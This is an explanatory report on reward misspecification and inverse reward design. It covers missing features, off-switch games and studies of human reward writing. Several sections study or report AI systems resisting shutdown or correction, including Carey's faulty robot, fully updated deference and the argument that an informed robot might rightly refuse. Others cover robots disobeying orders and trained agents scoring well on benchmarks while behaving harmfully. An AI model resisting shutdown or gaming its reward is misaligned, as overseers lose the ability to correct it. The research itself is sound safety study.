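A cautious robot avoids lava because some of the rewards it still considers possible penalise lava heavily. But it can only consider rewards written in its own features. If those features don't distinguish lava from dirt, no candidate reward can penalise one without penalising the other, so the robot has no reason to treat lava more cautiously than dirt.

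### When lava looks like dirt

In the last test environment, the short path crosses 2 dirt cells and 1 lava cell, and the long path crosses 6 dirt cells. If lava and dirt looked identical to the robot, it would count 3 dirt cells on the short path and 6 on the long one. The three candidates that differed only in the weight they gave lava would become one, because there would be no lava feature to weight.

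Every remaining candidate gives dirt a weight of −1, so the short path scores −3 and the long path −6 under all of them. Each path's average, worst case and CVaR therefore equal its score, and its standard deviation is 0. Changing the reference point makes no difference, because the short path always scores 3 higher. The robot crosses the lava, and its calculations show no uncertainty. If lava's true weight is −10, the short path's true score is −12, and the robot's regret is 6.

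Haug and colleagues measure how much harm such a blind spot can do. They consider a teacher who demonstrates a task to an agent with different features, and they define the teaching risk as

ρ = max of w*·v, over all v with Av = 0 and length at most 1.

Here w* is the vector of true weights, scaled to length 1, and A is the matrix that turns the true features into the ones the agent perceives. Each v is a change in the true feature counts that the agent cannot perceive, such as swapping a dirt cell for a lava cell. The risk ρ is 0 if no such change affects the true reward, and 1 if the true reward depends only on such changes. With weights of −1 for dirt and −10 for lava, and an agent that perceives only their total, ρ is about 0.63. If dirt and lava had equal weights, ρ would be 0.

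If the agent copies the teacher perfectly as far as it can tell, their true rewards differ by at most ρ times the distance between their true feature counts. A small ρ therefore guarantees good performance, but a large ρ allows a large loss.

A teacher who knows what the agent can't perceive may do better by demonstrating a suboptimal policy. In the row of five cells described earlier, the agent perceives only whether it is in the middle cell. If the teacher shuttles between the last two cells, she earns an average of 0.75 per step, but the agent may end up shuttling between the first two, which earns −0.75. If she instead shuttles between the middle cell and the one to its right, she earns only 0.25, but the only other deterministic policy that looks the same to the agent earns −0.25, so the worst outcome improves from −0.75 to −0.25.

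### Terrain described by colour

Inverse reward design can also fail when lava looks different from everything else. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method needs a prior that gives some probability to the true reward or a reasonable approximation of it. Their example is the robot mentioned earlier, which sees terrain as red, green and blue values, so a linear reward has only three weights.

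Suppose the colours are as follows, and the training environment has settled the rewards of the three familiar terrains at the values used in Lavaland:

| Terrain | Red | Green | Blue | True reward | Linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Target | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Dirt | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Lava | 1 | 0 | 0 | Very low | +1.2 |

Grass fixes the green weight at −0.2, the target then fixes the red weight at 1.2, and dirt fixes the blue weight at −2.7. Lava is pure red, so it scores 1.2, which is more than the target scores. Only one reward fits the evidence, so even a worst-case planner would head for the lava.

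Lavaland has 50 readings per cell, so fixing the rewards of the three familiar terrains leaves at least 47 directions in which candidate reward functions can differ on lava. With only three colour readings per cell, fixing those rewards would also fix the reward for lava. In practice, training would rarely determine the familiar rewards exactly, so the candidates would still differ somewhat on lava, but their rewards for it could be centred on the wrong value.

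### Certainty about a wrong answer

Bayes' rule compares candidates only with one another. If all of them are wrong, their probabilities still add up to 1, and more evidence usually concentrates the posterior on the candidate that predicts the evidence least badly.

For example, suppose Alice minds the robot crossing wet lawns but not dry ones, and the robot cannot perceive wetness. The robot considers two possibilities, that she minds it crossing grass or that she doesn't. It assumes she would write a proxy that leads round the lawn nine times in ten if she minds, and one time in ten if she doesn't. Alice writes proxies for ten environments, six with wet lawns and four with dry ones, so six lead round the lawn and four lead across. Each detour multiplies the odds that she minds grass by 9, and each crossing divides them by 9. Starting from even odds, the robot ends up with odds of 81 to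 1, or a probability of almost 99%, that she minds it crossing grass.

After 100 environments in the same proportions, the odds are about 10¹⁹ to 1. Yet the favoured candidate mispredicts four proxies in ten. The robot could add a third candidate under which Alice goes round 60% of the time, and this would fit better. But the robot would then be certain that Alice mildly dislikes grass and often makes mistakes, when she made none.

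Mindermann and colleagues tested what happens when the hypothesis space has the wrong form. A simulated designer answered 20 questions by choosing among linear rewards over 20 features. The designer's true reward was quadratic, so it also depended on products of features. An air traveller has a reward like this if she minds a stopover more when it falls at night. The researchers ran the inference once with quadratic candidate rewards and once with linear ones, then measured regret in environments the agent had not seen.

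With linear candidates, the posterior had low entropy, meaning that most of the probability was on a few rewards, but the agent's test regret was high. With quadratic candidates, the agent did well, even though the designer's answers were still linear rewards. The experiment isolates the effect of the hypothesis space because the simulated designer made the kind of mistakes that the inference assumed. It did not test cautious planning, since the agent always used the average of its posterior. But a cautious planner relies on disagreement among candidate rewards, and a low-entropy posterior would have contained little of it.

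### Obedience with too few or too many features

A robot whose feature set lacks something that matters might still be safe if it obeyed people. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied when a robot that infers preferences should follow orders. In each round of their simulation, a person orders one of 10 actions, and the robot either obeys or takes a different action. Each action has 10 randomly drawn features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. Only the person knows the weights, but the robot can estimate them from past orders.

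The person sometimes gives a poor order. The paper's β measures noise, so a higher value means more mistakes, the opposite of this report's rationality parameter. The paper uses β = 2, which corresponds to a rationality parameter of 0.5. The person is then e times as likely to order one action as another worth two points less.

With a correct model, the robot can do better than it would by following the person's orders, because the person's mistakes average out over many rounds. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that acts on its posterior average never does worse in expectation than one that always obeys. They call the difference the autonomy advantage, which the robot can have only if it sometimes disobeys.

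In the next experiments, the robot had the wrong number of features. It used the weights that made the person's orders most likely, instead of a full posterior over weights.

| The robot's features | Obedience | Reward compared with always obeying |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Falls as the robot learns which orders are mistakes | Higher |
| Some surplus | Higher than with the correct features | Higher, and eventually as high as with the correct features |
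| Some missing | Lower than it should be | Can be lower |

A missing feature makes the robot less obedient because sensible orders look like mistakes. Suppose Alice keeps ordering the robot to take long dirt routes around lava that looks like dirt to it. The robot might at first conclude that she likes dirt. But if she prefers shorter routes wherever there is no lava, it will eventually conclude that the detours are mistakes and take the short path against her orders.

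Some orders can't be right under any reward the robot can express. If it perceives a single feature, the best action is always the one with the most or the least of that feature. With 10 actions to choose from, a robot that acts on its estimate of the reward would never carry out the other eight, whatever the person wanted. Extra features make the robot more likely to obey, because they give it more ways to explain an order as sensible.

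This suggests a test for missing features. If none are missing, a robot that picks the most likely weights after a single order should nearly always agree with that order, since some set of weights usually makes the ordered action the best choice. Milli and colleagues had the robot obey its first ten orders and check, for each one, whether weights fitted to that order alone would have led it to the same action. If the actions differed too often, the robot kept obeying permanently. Otherwise it began to act on its own estimates. This robot earned more reward than one without the test when features were missing, and did just as well when none were.

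The test can detect a missing feature that makes orders look strange, but not one that makes two different orders look the same. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, imagines a robot that can't distinguish between two actions, one good and one bad. Whenever it tries to perform either, it performs the bad one. The person orders the good action every time, so the robot predicts every order correctly and passes the test, but it performs the bad action forever.

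### Would the robot let Alice switch it off?

Uncertainty about the true reward can give a robot a reason to accept being switched off. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to Alice and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If Alice knows the plan's value, letting her decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she will stop the plan whenever it is bad.

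*The Veto Variable* (2026) sets out the conditions for this argument, which comes from a model called the off-switch game. The robot's uncertainty must be well calibrated, and it must regard the person's decisions as good evidence about the true reward. Suppose a robot is certain its plan is worth +10 and expects Alice to switch it off by mistake one time in ten. It values letting her decide at 9 and going ahead at 10, so it goes ahead. The robot that mistakes lava for dirt is in this position, because the short path is better under every reward it considers.

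Carey shows how a programming error can have the same effect. In one game, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one is worth 1, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The robot's reward has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that makes the robot value the risky action at 2 + 52θ. A faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person says. In 5% of games this loses 50 points, so the average score is negative.

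He then tries several kinds of off switch and asks whether the person has any strategy that wins on average:

| Off switch | Can the person win on average? |
|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey it | No |
| The robot must obey, and cannot avoid it | Yes, for example 0.9 points |
| The robot must obey, but can avoid the state where it works | No |
| The robot gets a large reward for shutting down | No, because it shuts down even when it works properly |
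| The robot gets as much for shutting down as for carrying on | Only if avoiding the switch costs it something |

A faulty robot ignores the first switch because, by its own reward, carrying on is worth 54 when θ is 1. More information about θ wouldn't help, since the robot prefers the risky action for both values. Carey argues that an off switch exists for cases where everything else has gone wrong, so it should work even if there are errors in the prior or reward. He recommends a small module that engineers can check thoroughly and a robot with no incentive to remove it.

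Learning can also remove a robot's incentive to defer, even without a programming error. A capable robot might expect to discover what Alice wants by observing her, so it could prefer to stay on and act on what it learns instead of letting her stop it now. Once it has learned all it can, it gains no new information from her decision. If some uncertainty remains that no observation could resolve, the robot can average over it, which amounts to acting on a single fixed reward. This objection is known as the problem of fully updated deference.

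One reply is that a fully informed robot might be right to refuse to be switched off. If its hypothesis space included the true reward from the start, and the evidence was good enough to identify it, then carrying on is what Alice would want on full consideration. On this view, the danger comes from leaving out the true reward, and the remedy is a better prior. Critics answer that nobody knows how to write such a prior for human values, and that an off switch was meant to protect people until somebody does.

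Another reply is that full updating may be a long way off. Until then, uncertainty could still prevent many mistakes, and researchers could improve the robot's model of people as its abilities grow. This is plausible for features whose weights the robot is still uncertain about. It doesn't help with a missing feature, because the robot has no uncertainty about it. A robot that can't distinguish lava from dirt therefore has the problem of fully updated deference from the start.

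The incentive to defer is sensitive to other assumptions too. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines what happens if the game is played more than once, the person is not fully rational, or asking for feedback carries a penalty. Small changes like these can lead the robot to resist correction, although it may still behave well enough to avoid the worst outcomes.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi instead makes deference a goal in its own right. The design gives deference and access to the off switch strict priority over the task reward, so a mistaken task reward can't outweigh an order to stop. Nayebi proves that the robot defers in a version of the off-switch game where it observes only part of the situation. But the robot still has to recognise an order to stop, so Carey's example of two actions that look the same would presumably be a problem here too.

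### Errors in the model of behaviour

Inferring a reward also requires a model of how people's goals lead to their actions. This model can be wrong even if the robot has every relevant feature. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone with nine days to finish a tedious task, who cares about it but puts it off until the last day. Their algorithm assumes that people act optimally apart from random mistakes. Someone who acted optimally would do the task on the first day or never, so after six days of waiting the algorithm assigns a very high probability to her not caring about it. When she finally does the task, the estimate jumps back to roughly where it began, because the algorithm now treats all her choices as highly random. An algorithm that allows for procrastination never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

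Better predictions don't necessarily mean a better estimate of the reward. Steinhardt and Evans also imagine someone who does a boring job for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. An algorithm that infers she enjoys boring work predicts her behaviour correctly on 99% of days. One that identifies her goal but makes a few small mistakes about how she pursues it could easily score lower. The first algorithm's error would show only when circumstances changed. For instance, if a shortcut to the goal appeared, it would predict that she would carry on with the boring work.

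In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the error in an inferred reward by its distance from the true reward, on a scale from 0, where the two rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that an algorithm cannot guarantee an error below 0.5 if it assumes even a slightly wrong discount rate, which is how much less a person values later rewards (Theorem 4), or slightly wrong probabilities for what each action leads to (Theorem 5).

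Potential shaping helps explain why. Suppose a reward function adds 980 points for entering a room, subtracts 20 for each step spent there, and subtracts 1,000 for leaving. For someone who values each step's reward at 98% of the previous step's, these points always cancel out, so they can't be inferred from her behaviour. For someone whose rate is 99%, entering the room and staying forever loses 1,000 points in total. An algorithm that assumes the wrong rate may therefore include rewards that it treats as harmless but that change which policy is best.

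These are worst-case results, and errors in practice may be smaller. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites experiments with models of behaviour from psychology, in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward but better models reduced them. A wrong rationality parameter also does less harm than a wrong discount rate. Skalse and Abate report that, for a standard model of noisy choice, it only rescales the inferred reward, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The parameter still matters in inverse reward design, because it affects how quickly the robot rules out candidate rewards and therefore how cautious it is.

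*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting examples of what people do in tasks whose rewards are already known. A program can then learn to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without assuming a model of how people behave. This could correct for procrastination, but the known rewards would still have to include whatever matters.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more encouraging result for an expert who is slightly mistaken about the task and so acts on a reward close to the true one. If the algorithm can represent this mistaken reward, and the expert follows it in every environment, the learned reward works about as well in a new environment as the expert would, apart from the usual error due to limited data.

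Missing features can easily break that condition. When Alice avoids wet lawns and crosses dry ones, no single reward based on grass explains what she does in every environment. Skalse and Abate also assume that the true reward is among those the algorithm considers. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) makes the same assumption, though it allows for an expert whose behaviour the learner cannot reproduce. It looks for a policy that does well under every reward in a given class, but this offers no protection if the true reward is outside the class. Most of this theory therefore covers how inference can fail even with the right features, with less on the further problems a missing feature causes.

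### Does it help to add more features?

Milli and colleagues conclude that it is far better to give a robot too many features than too few. In their simulation, extra features did little harm. Every feature varied at random from one round to the next, so each order gave the robot evidence about all the weights, and it eventually learned that the weights on irrelevant features were close to zero.

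If Alice adds a lava detector but still trains the robot where there is no lava, the robot never learns lava's weight, as the argument about differences in feature counts showed. The detector still helps, because it lets the robot represent its uncertainty about lava instead of being wrongly confident. A cautious planner can then avoid the lava if there is another route to the target.

The same thing happens with every irrelevant feature that doesn't vary in training. Suppose the robot has 5 such features, say shadows or unusual textures, and each appears independently on 1% of the cells in the test environment. About 61% of ten-cell paths then contain none of them, so the robot can usually find a route it considers safe. With 50 such features, fewer than 1% of ten-cell paths contain none, so a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would reject almost every ten-cell route because of something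 harmless.

More features also require more evidence, even when all of them matter. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, point out that people's demonstrations often don't cover some features well enough, which leaves the reward ambiguous and can lead to bad behaviour later. The problem grows quickly when features can interact. A linear reward over 20 features has 20 weights, but a quadratic one has 230, counting the squares and the products of pairs. Mindermann and colleagues could handle this only by choosing their questions carefully, since random questions and ordinary inverse reward design both did worse.

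Adding a few well-chosen features is therefore better than adding many. Haug and colleagues propose that the teacher repeatedly add whichever feature lowers the teaching risk most. For the robot that confuses lava with dirt, a single feature that separates the two reduces the risk from 0.63 to 0. But the teacher can calculate the reduction in risk only if she knows both the true weights and what the agent perceives, and Alice left lava out because she never thought of it.

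## Do real designers make the mistakes the method assumes?

A robot with every feature it needs can still misread Alice's proxy if it is wrong about how she came to write it. Inverse reward design assumes that the robot knows:

- which environment Alice had in mind,
- how she expected the robot to behave there under each proxy,
- which proxies she could have written,
- what her mistakes are like, namely random, with better proxies always more likely than worse ones.

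Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not test these assumptions on people. In the two Lavaland conditions with named features, they drew the proxy at random, and in the other two they set its values themselves. They acknowledged that real designers may make systematic errors and planned to study those errors.

### When the robot is wrong about what Alice had in mind

Suppose Alice tested only on ground without lava, but the robot's records wrongly list a test map with lava. On that map, the short path crosses 2 dirt cells and 1 lava cell, and the long path crosses 6 dirt cells. Her proxy gives lava no weight, so it sends the robot down the short path. The robot then infers that she saw it take this path and approved.

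If β is 1 and Alice had two proxies to choose from, one for each path, a designer who puts −10 on lava would write this proxy with probability 0.002. The probability is 0.98 for a designer who is neutral about lava and almost 1 for one who gives it +10. The robot therefore treats Alice's omission of lava as evidence that she doesn't object to it. If it started with equal odds on the three kinds of designer, its probability that lava is bad falls from 33% to 0.1%. The short path's CVaR at α = 0.95 is then about −2.2, against −6 for the long path, so even a cautious robot crosses the lava.

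The opposite mistake is usually less harmful. If Alice did test on gravel but the records omit it, the robot remains unsure about gravel and takes unnecessary detours around it.

The robot can also be wrong about the behaviour Alice expected. The simulated bird's best reward put most of its weight on novelty to make up for the bird's poor planning. A robot that assumed this reward was written for a perfect planner would infer that the designer cared mostly about novelty.

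Random mistakes tend to cancel out across environments, while systematic ones add up. Suppose Alice writes proxies for ten environments, her true reward favours the better path by one point in each, and the robot's only other candidate favours the worse path by one point. With β at 1, each proxy shifts the odds by a factor of about 2.7 towards one candidate or the other. If seven proxies lead to the better path and three to the worse, the odds are about 55 to 1 in favour of her true reward. If a bias makes all ten lead to the worse path, the odds are about 22,000 to 1 against it.

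### When the robot is wrong about her options

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about the options a person had. For example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught her eye, and she never notices a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that thinks she compared the two concludes that she prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. A robot can make the same mistake with a proxy reward, because it never sees the designer's alternatives.

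They simulated people demonstrating routes across four grids with lava, and gave the robot a wrong list of the routes each person could have chosen. Regret is the loss compared with a robot that has the right list, so negative regret means the robot happened to do better with the wrong list.

| The robot's list of options | Could the person choose the best option on either list? | Average regret |
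|---|---|---|
| Too short | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too long | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too long | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was 0 in every row, so most mistakes did no harm, but the worst case in the last row reached 24.7. That row is the only one where the person's choice could be the worst option on the robot's list, and when that happens, the robot learns the opposite of the truth.

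Alice's first training environment can show the same effect. She could write a proxy that yields path A, which crosses 4 dirt cells, or one that yields path B, which crosses 1 dirt cell and 2 grass cells. She writes the proxy for A. Suppose the environment also has a shortcut, path C, which crosses 2 dirt cells. The robot's planner finds it only if the proxy includes a bonus for passing a certain gate, and Alice never thought of including one. The robot considers two candidates, one in which she dislikes dirt and grass (−1 and −2) and one in which she likes them (+1 and +2).

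If the robot knows that she chose between A and B, it estimates a 27% probability that she likes them. If it thinks she also considered C, the probability rises to 69%, because she seems to have turned down a shorter route. If it thinks she considered C but not B, the probability is 88%.

Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring towards a long list. This reduces the harm but doesn't remove it. In another of their experiments, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot's list also included one that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The robot treated the person's route through lava as a deliberate choice, and its regret was 0.67.

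### How people write rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly graduate students, write rewards. Each had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings for a version of Singh and colleagues' grid task, in which an agent should eat as often as possible but cannot eat while thirsty. The designers of the ten best agents would get a $10 bonus.

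A reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. No feature was missing, because a reward of 1 for being fed and 0 otherwise expresses the goal exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Still, 16 of the 30 designers submitted a reward that failed in at least one layout of the grid. 25 of the rewards worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners. Booth and colleagues regard this dependence on the layout as support for inverse reward design.

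The errors had a pattern, though. In 83% of cases, the participant scored each of the four states by how good they judged it to be. But an agent maximises its total reward over 200 steps, so how long it can stay in each state also matters. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. Under this reward, the agent does best by standing at the water and drinking forever. Only 30% of participants remarked on how rewards accumulate.

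An agent using inverse reward design would misread these four numbers even in the layout where their author tested them. The agent considers only the behaviour the numbers produce, so it would infer that the author wanted it to drink and never eat. A person reading the numbers would notice that the state of being fed and not thirsty has the highest value.

Participants also tended to fit their rewards to the algorithm they were using. They tried about four rewards each on average. Of the 22 who tried more than one and submitted a reward that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had tried another that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant tried a reward that scored 138,092 with a standard algorithm but submitted one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

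In a separate computation, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents learned from them. Changing the discount rate from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a correlation of 0.07. A robot that doesn't know which algorithm and settings Alice used may therefore be badly wrong about the behaviour she saw.

Published driving rewards consistently penalise crashes too lightly. For each of nine rewards, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked scored higher than driving. For example, if a completed trip scores 10, a crash −90 and staying parked 0, driving scores higher as long as more than nine trips in ten succeed. All nine rewards allowed more crashes per kilometre than a rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the US, and the strictest allowed about 2,000 times as many. One of the nine was for a racing game,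 where real-world standards don't apply. Random errors would have made some of the rewards too strict, but designers have a reason to be lenient, because a car that is still learning may respond to a heavy crash penalty by never moving.

Language models that write rewards have biases too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes a reward, a program trains an agent on it, and the model revises the reward based on the results. These rewards typically far outperform human-written ones. On a set of humanoid-robot tasks, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but two of the paper's authors watched videos of the trained agents and judged all nine unnatural. In another simulation, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to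 cause severe pain.

This was a small study, and the benchmark rewards were partly at fault, since a scripted humanoid that hopped backwards scored about as well. But many of these systems keep whichever reward leads to the highest benchmark score, so they will tend to favour behaviour whose faults don't lower that score.

Automated reward writing does reduce the robot's guesswork. In one run, a language model wrote eight rewards for pressing a button, and training on them produced success rates from 0% to 89%. A robot with the records of this run could look up which proxy rewards were available and how an agent behaved when trained on each.

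Some of the variation between human designers looks random. One of Booth and colleagues' participants said of a value, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value". But many designers share the habits of ranking states one at a time, rewarding intermediate steps and penalising crashes too lightly. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) identifies redundancy as another recurring fault. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs, and so counts damage to the car twice.

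### Can the robot learn the biases as well?

A robot might try to infer Alice's biases and her true reward together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. They represent a person as a reward and a planner, a function that turns any reward into a policy and contains all of the person's skill and bias. Any observed policy is compatible with every reward, because for each reward there is some planner that produces that policy. Without assumptions about the planner, an agent cannot guarantee that its regret will be less than half the maximum possible.

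Preferring simple explanations usually helps with problems like this. Here, some of the simplest explanations are absurd:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces π whatever the reward.
- The person is perfectly rational, and wants only to take the action that π gives in each situation.
- The person wants to avoid those actions, and always picks the worst option.

Once π is known, each of these takes only a little extra code to write down. A realistic account takes more, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. For instance, seeing an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account needs more code, but they do not prove it. They do prove that every explanation has a mirror image of about the same complexity, in which the person wants the opposite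 and plans in reverse. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy.

The argument applies to inverse reward design with little change. The planner here is whatever turns Alice's true reward into a written proxy. In the designer model, β and the true weights w appear only as the product βw. A designer with weights w and β = 1 therefore writes each proxy with the same probability as a designer with weights −w and β = −1. The second designer wants the opposite and tends to pick bad proxies. At β = 0, every true reward fits the proxies equally well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues exclude these cases by assuming that β is positive, and no number of proxies from Alice could confirm that assumption.

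A written reward contains more information than the behaviour it produces. Alice wrote −3 for grass, and most readers would conclude that she dislikes it. But this assumes that people give negative numbers to things they dislike. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and don't object to them. They think people must share many of them, since people often agree about what someone else wants. But they claim that a machine cannot learn all of them from observation, so someone has to build some in.

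Knowing how a person reached a decision can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who calls against a confident opponent. She may want to win money, and have calculated from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and have judged from his manner that he has the better hand. She calls either way, so an observer would need to know her reasoning to tell which she wants. Booth and colleagues asked participants to think aloud, and so learned that they were ranking states. A robot could use a designer's notes in the same way, if it understood them correctly.

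### How good does the model have to be?

Almost no mistake about Alice's biases would remove the robot's uncertainty about lava. Lava never appears in training, so its weight cannot affect which proxy Alice chooses, as long as she chooses by judging, however badly, how the robot would do there. A wrong model of her errors can therefore mislead the robot about grass and dirt, but it gives the robot no reason to become confident about lava. This helps explain why a crude model of the designer still did better in Lavaland than taking the proxy literally. An accurate record of the training environment also matters more for avoiding lava than an accurate model of Alice's mistakes.

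Taking the reward literally can work better when a designer shows foresight. A designer who judges states one at a time might give a pot of gold +50 because gold is good, without testing the robot near gold. A robot that takes the reward literally would go to the gold. Inverse reward design would ignore the +50, so a cautious robot using it might stay away.

For features that do vary in training, a roughly correct model may be enough. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied robots that learn from demonstrations. They first prove a pessimistic result for continuous actions. Whatever model the robot uses and whatever data it has, there could be a person who behaves almost as the model predicts but whose true weights are far from the ones the robot infers. To construct this person, they alter the behaviour at exactly the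 actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Under further assumptions, they prove a more encouraging bound:

average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × D

Here D measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's actual behaviour, and c measures how sharply the probability of an action changes with the weights. If c is 0.5 and D is 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.04, or a distance of about 0.2. Halving D halves the bound on the squared error. In grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, small errors in the model also led to small errors in the weights, including when the demonstrations came from real people.

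The bound requires c to be positive for every weight, so it doesn't cover the lava example, where lava's weight has no effect on behaviour in training. Hong and colleagues also note that a small error in the weights can cause a large loss in some test environments. Their result is therefore consistent with Skalse and Abate's worst-case theorems, which concern how a reward ranks policies.

In the experiments in *Human irrationality* (2021), assuming that people made random mistakes when they were irrational in other ways harmed reward inference much more than the irrationality itself did. One simulated person was short-sighted and took a small reward nearby because she could not see a larger one further away. A robot that assumed she could see both would conclude that the small one was worth nearly as much. The designers who judged states one at a time were short-sighted in a similar way,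 so modelling this might improve inference considerably.

Such a model could be learned from tasks where people's goal is already known, as *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) proposes. Booth and colleagues' study provides this kind of data for reward writing, since they set the goal and recorded the rewards people wrote for it. From enough examples, a program could learn to treat a designer's numbers as a ranking of states. Booth and colleagues suggest building a method that handles systematic errors on top of inverse reward design.

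A study of thirty people working on one small grid is too small to show which errors would carry over to cars or household robots. A designer's errors may also change with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for learning the errors people make assume that people's behaviour stays fixed. Someone who tries four rewards in an hour learns along the way, and by the fourth may no longer make the mistake they made in the first.

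## Can the agent learn more by questioning the designer?

So far, Alice has written her proxies unprompted and the robot has inferred what it could from them. But designers usually test a reward, see something go wrong and revise it. A robot could treat each revision as further evidence and also choose what Alice considers next. Three methods do this with the designer model already described.

### A separate proxy for each environment

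Designers usually try to write one reward that works in several environments, but a change that fixes the robot's behaviour in one environment often spoils it in another. Ratner and colleagues call this approach joint design. Their alternative, described earlier, is independent design, in which the designer writes a separate proxy for each environment.

The separate proxies may look inconsistent. Suppose the robot must cross either 3 dirt cells or 2 grass cells on one map, and Alice writes −1 for dirt and −3 for grass. On another map, it must cross either 3 grass cells or 2 gravel cells, and she writes −1 for grass and −2 for gravel. Her two numbers for grass disagree, but the robot uses only the behaviour they produce, which is to take the dirt on the first map and the grass on the second. If she made no mistakes and dislikes all three, a grass cell is at least 1.5 times as bad as a dirt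 cell, and a gravel cell is at least 1.5 times as bad as a grass cell. Gravel is then at least 2.25 times as bad as dirt, although she never compared the two directly. On a third map, the robot would therefore rather cross 4 dirt cells than 2 gravel cells.

If Alice found a single proxy that produced the same behaviour on both maps, the robot would reach the same posterior. Any advantage of independent design must therefore come from people working faster or making fewer mistakes. Ratner and colleagues therefore tested it on people.

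In the first study, 30 people recruited online used sliders to set the weights of different terrains on five grid maps, first for each map separately (independent design) and then for all five together (joint design). Ratner and colleagues chose a true reward for comparison, showed participants the path it produced on each map, and asked for a reward that would produce the same path. They then measured regret on 100 new maps. With independent design, participants finished faster, regret was lower, and the average ease-of-use rating was 5.49, compared with 2.35 for joint design. Because everyone did the independent task first, any benefit from practice would have favoured joint design.

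The second study had 60 participants and used a simulated seven-joint robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. The four features were the arm's distances from the person's head, the person's torso, the vase and the table. The results had the same pattern. Averaged over the two studies, independent design took 51.4% less time, led to 69.8% less regret and scored 84.6% higher for ease of use.

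Some of the reduction in regret might have come from the inference rather than from designing the proxies separately. To check, Ratner and colleagues ran the same inference on the jointly designed proxies, treating each proxy as if the participant had chosen it separately for every map. In the grid study, this lowered the regret of joint design, but independent design still did significantly better.

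Further grid studies varied the number of terrains per map and the number of maps. Independent design worked best when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. With only two terrains per map, the trade-offs were simple either way, and with all five, each map was as complicated as the whole problem. Independent design led to lower regret with three, five, seven or nine maps, but it saved a significant amount of time only with five maps.

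These studies also showed that the robot learns less from easy maps. A map is easy if many different rewards produce the right path, because the designer soon finds one of them. Having so many rewards that work also means the robot can't rule out many candidate rewards, and regret on new maps was higher when the training maps were easy.

Participants could see the path they were supposed to produce, but Alice would have to choose the maps and decide what good driving looks like on each one.

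### Comparing second-best options

Mindermann and colleagues have the designer answer a series of small questions instead of writing a reward from scratch. Their example is an assistant that buys plane tickets. Alice's true reward is −1 for each dollar, −5 for each stop and −3 for an overnight flight. With the details filled in, the flights available in training might be as follows:

| Flight | Stops | Overnight | Alice's true score | Score for someone who doesn't mind overnight flights |
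|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 1 | Yes | −14 | −11 |
| $7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | −7 |
| $8 | 1 | No | −13 | −13 |

Alice's first proxy penalises only the price, so the assistant picks the $6 flight. She adds −5 for each stop, and the assistant picks the $7 flight, the one she wants. She stops there and forgets to penalise overnight flights, since that omission has not yet led the assistant to wrongly choose one. Later it buys her a cheap overnight ticket when she would have paid a little more to fly by day.

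Ordinary inverse reward design doesn't prevent this, because the $7 flight is the best choice for both kinds of traveller. Suppose there is one possible proxy for each flight and β is 1. Alice would write the proxy for the $7 flight with probability 0.94, and someone who doesn't mind overnight flights would write it with probability 0.98. After seeing that proxy, an assistant that started with even odds would put the probability that Alice minds overnight flights at 49%.

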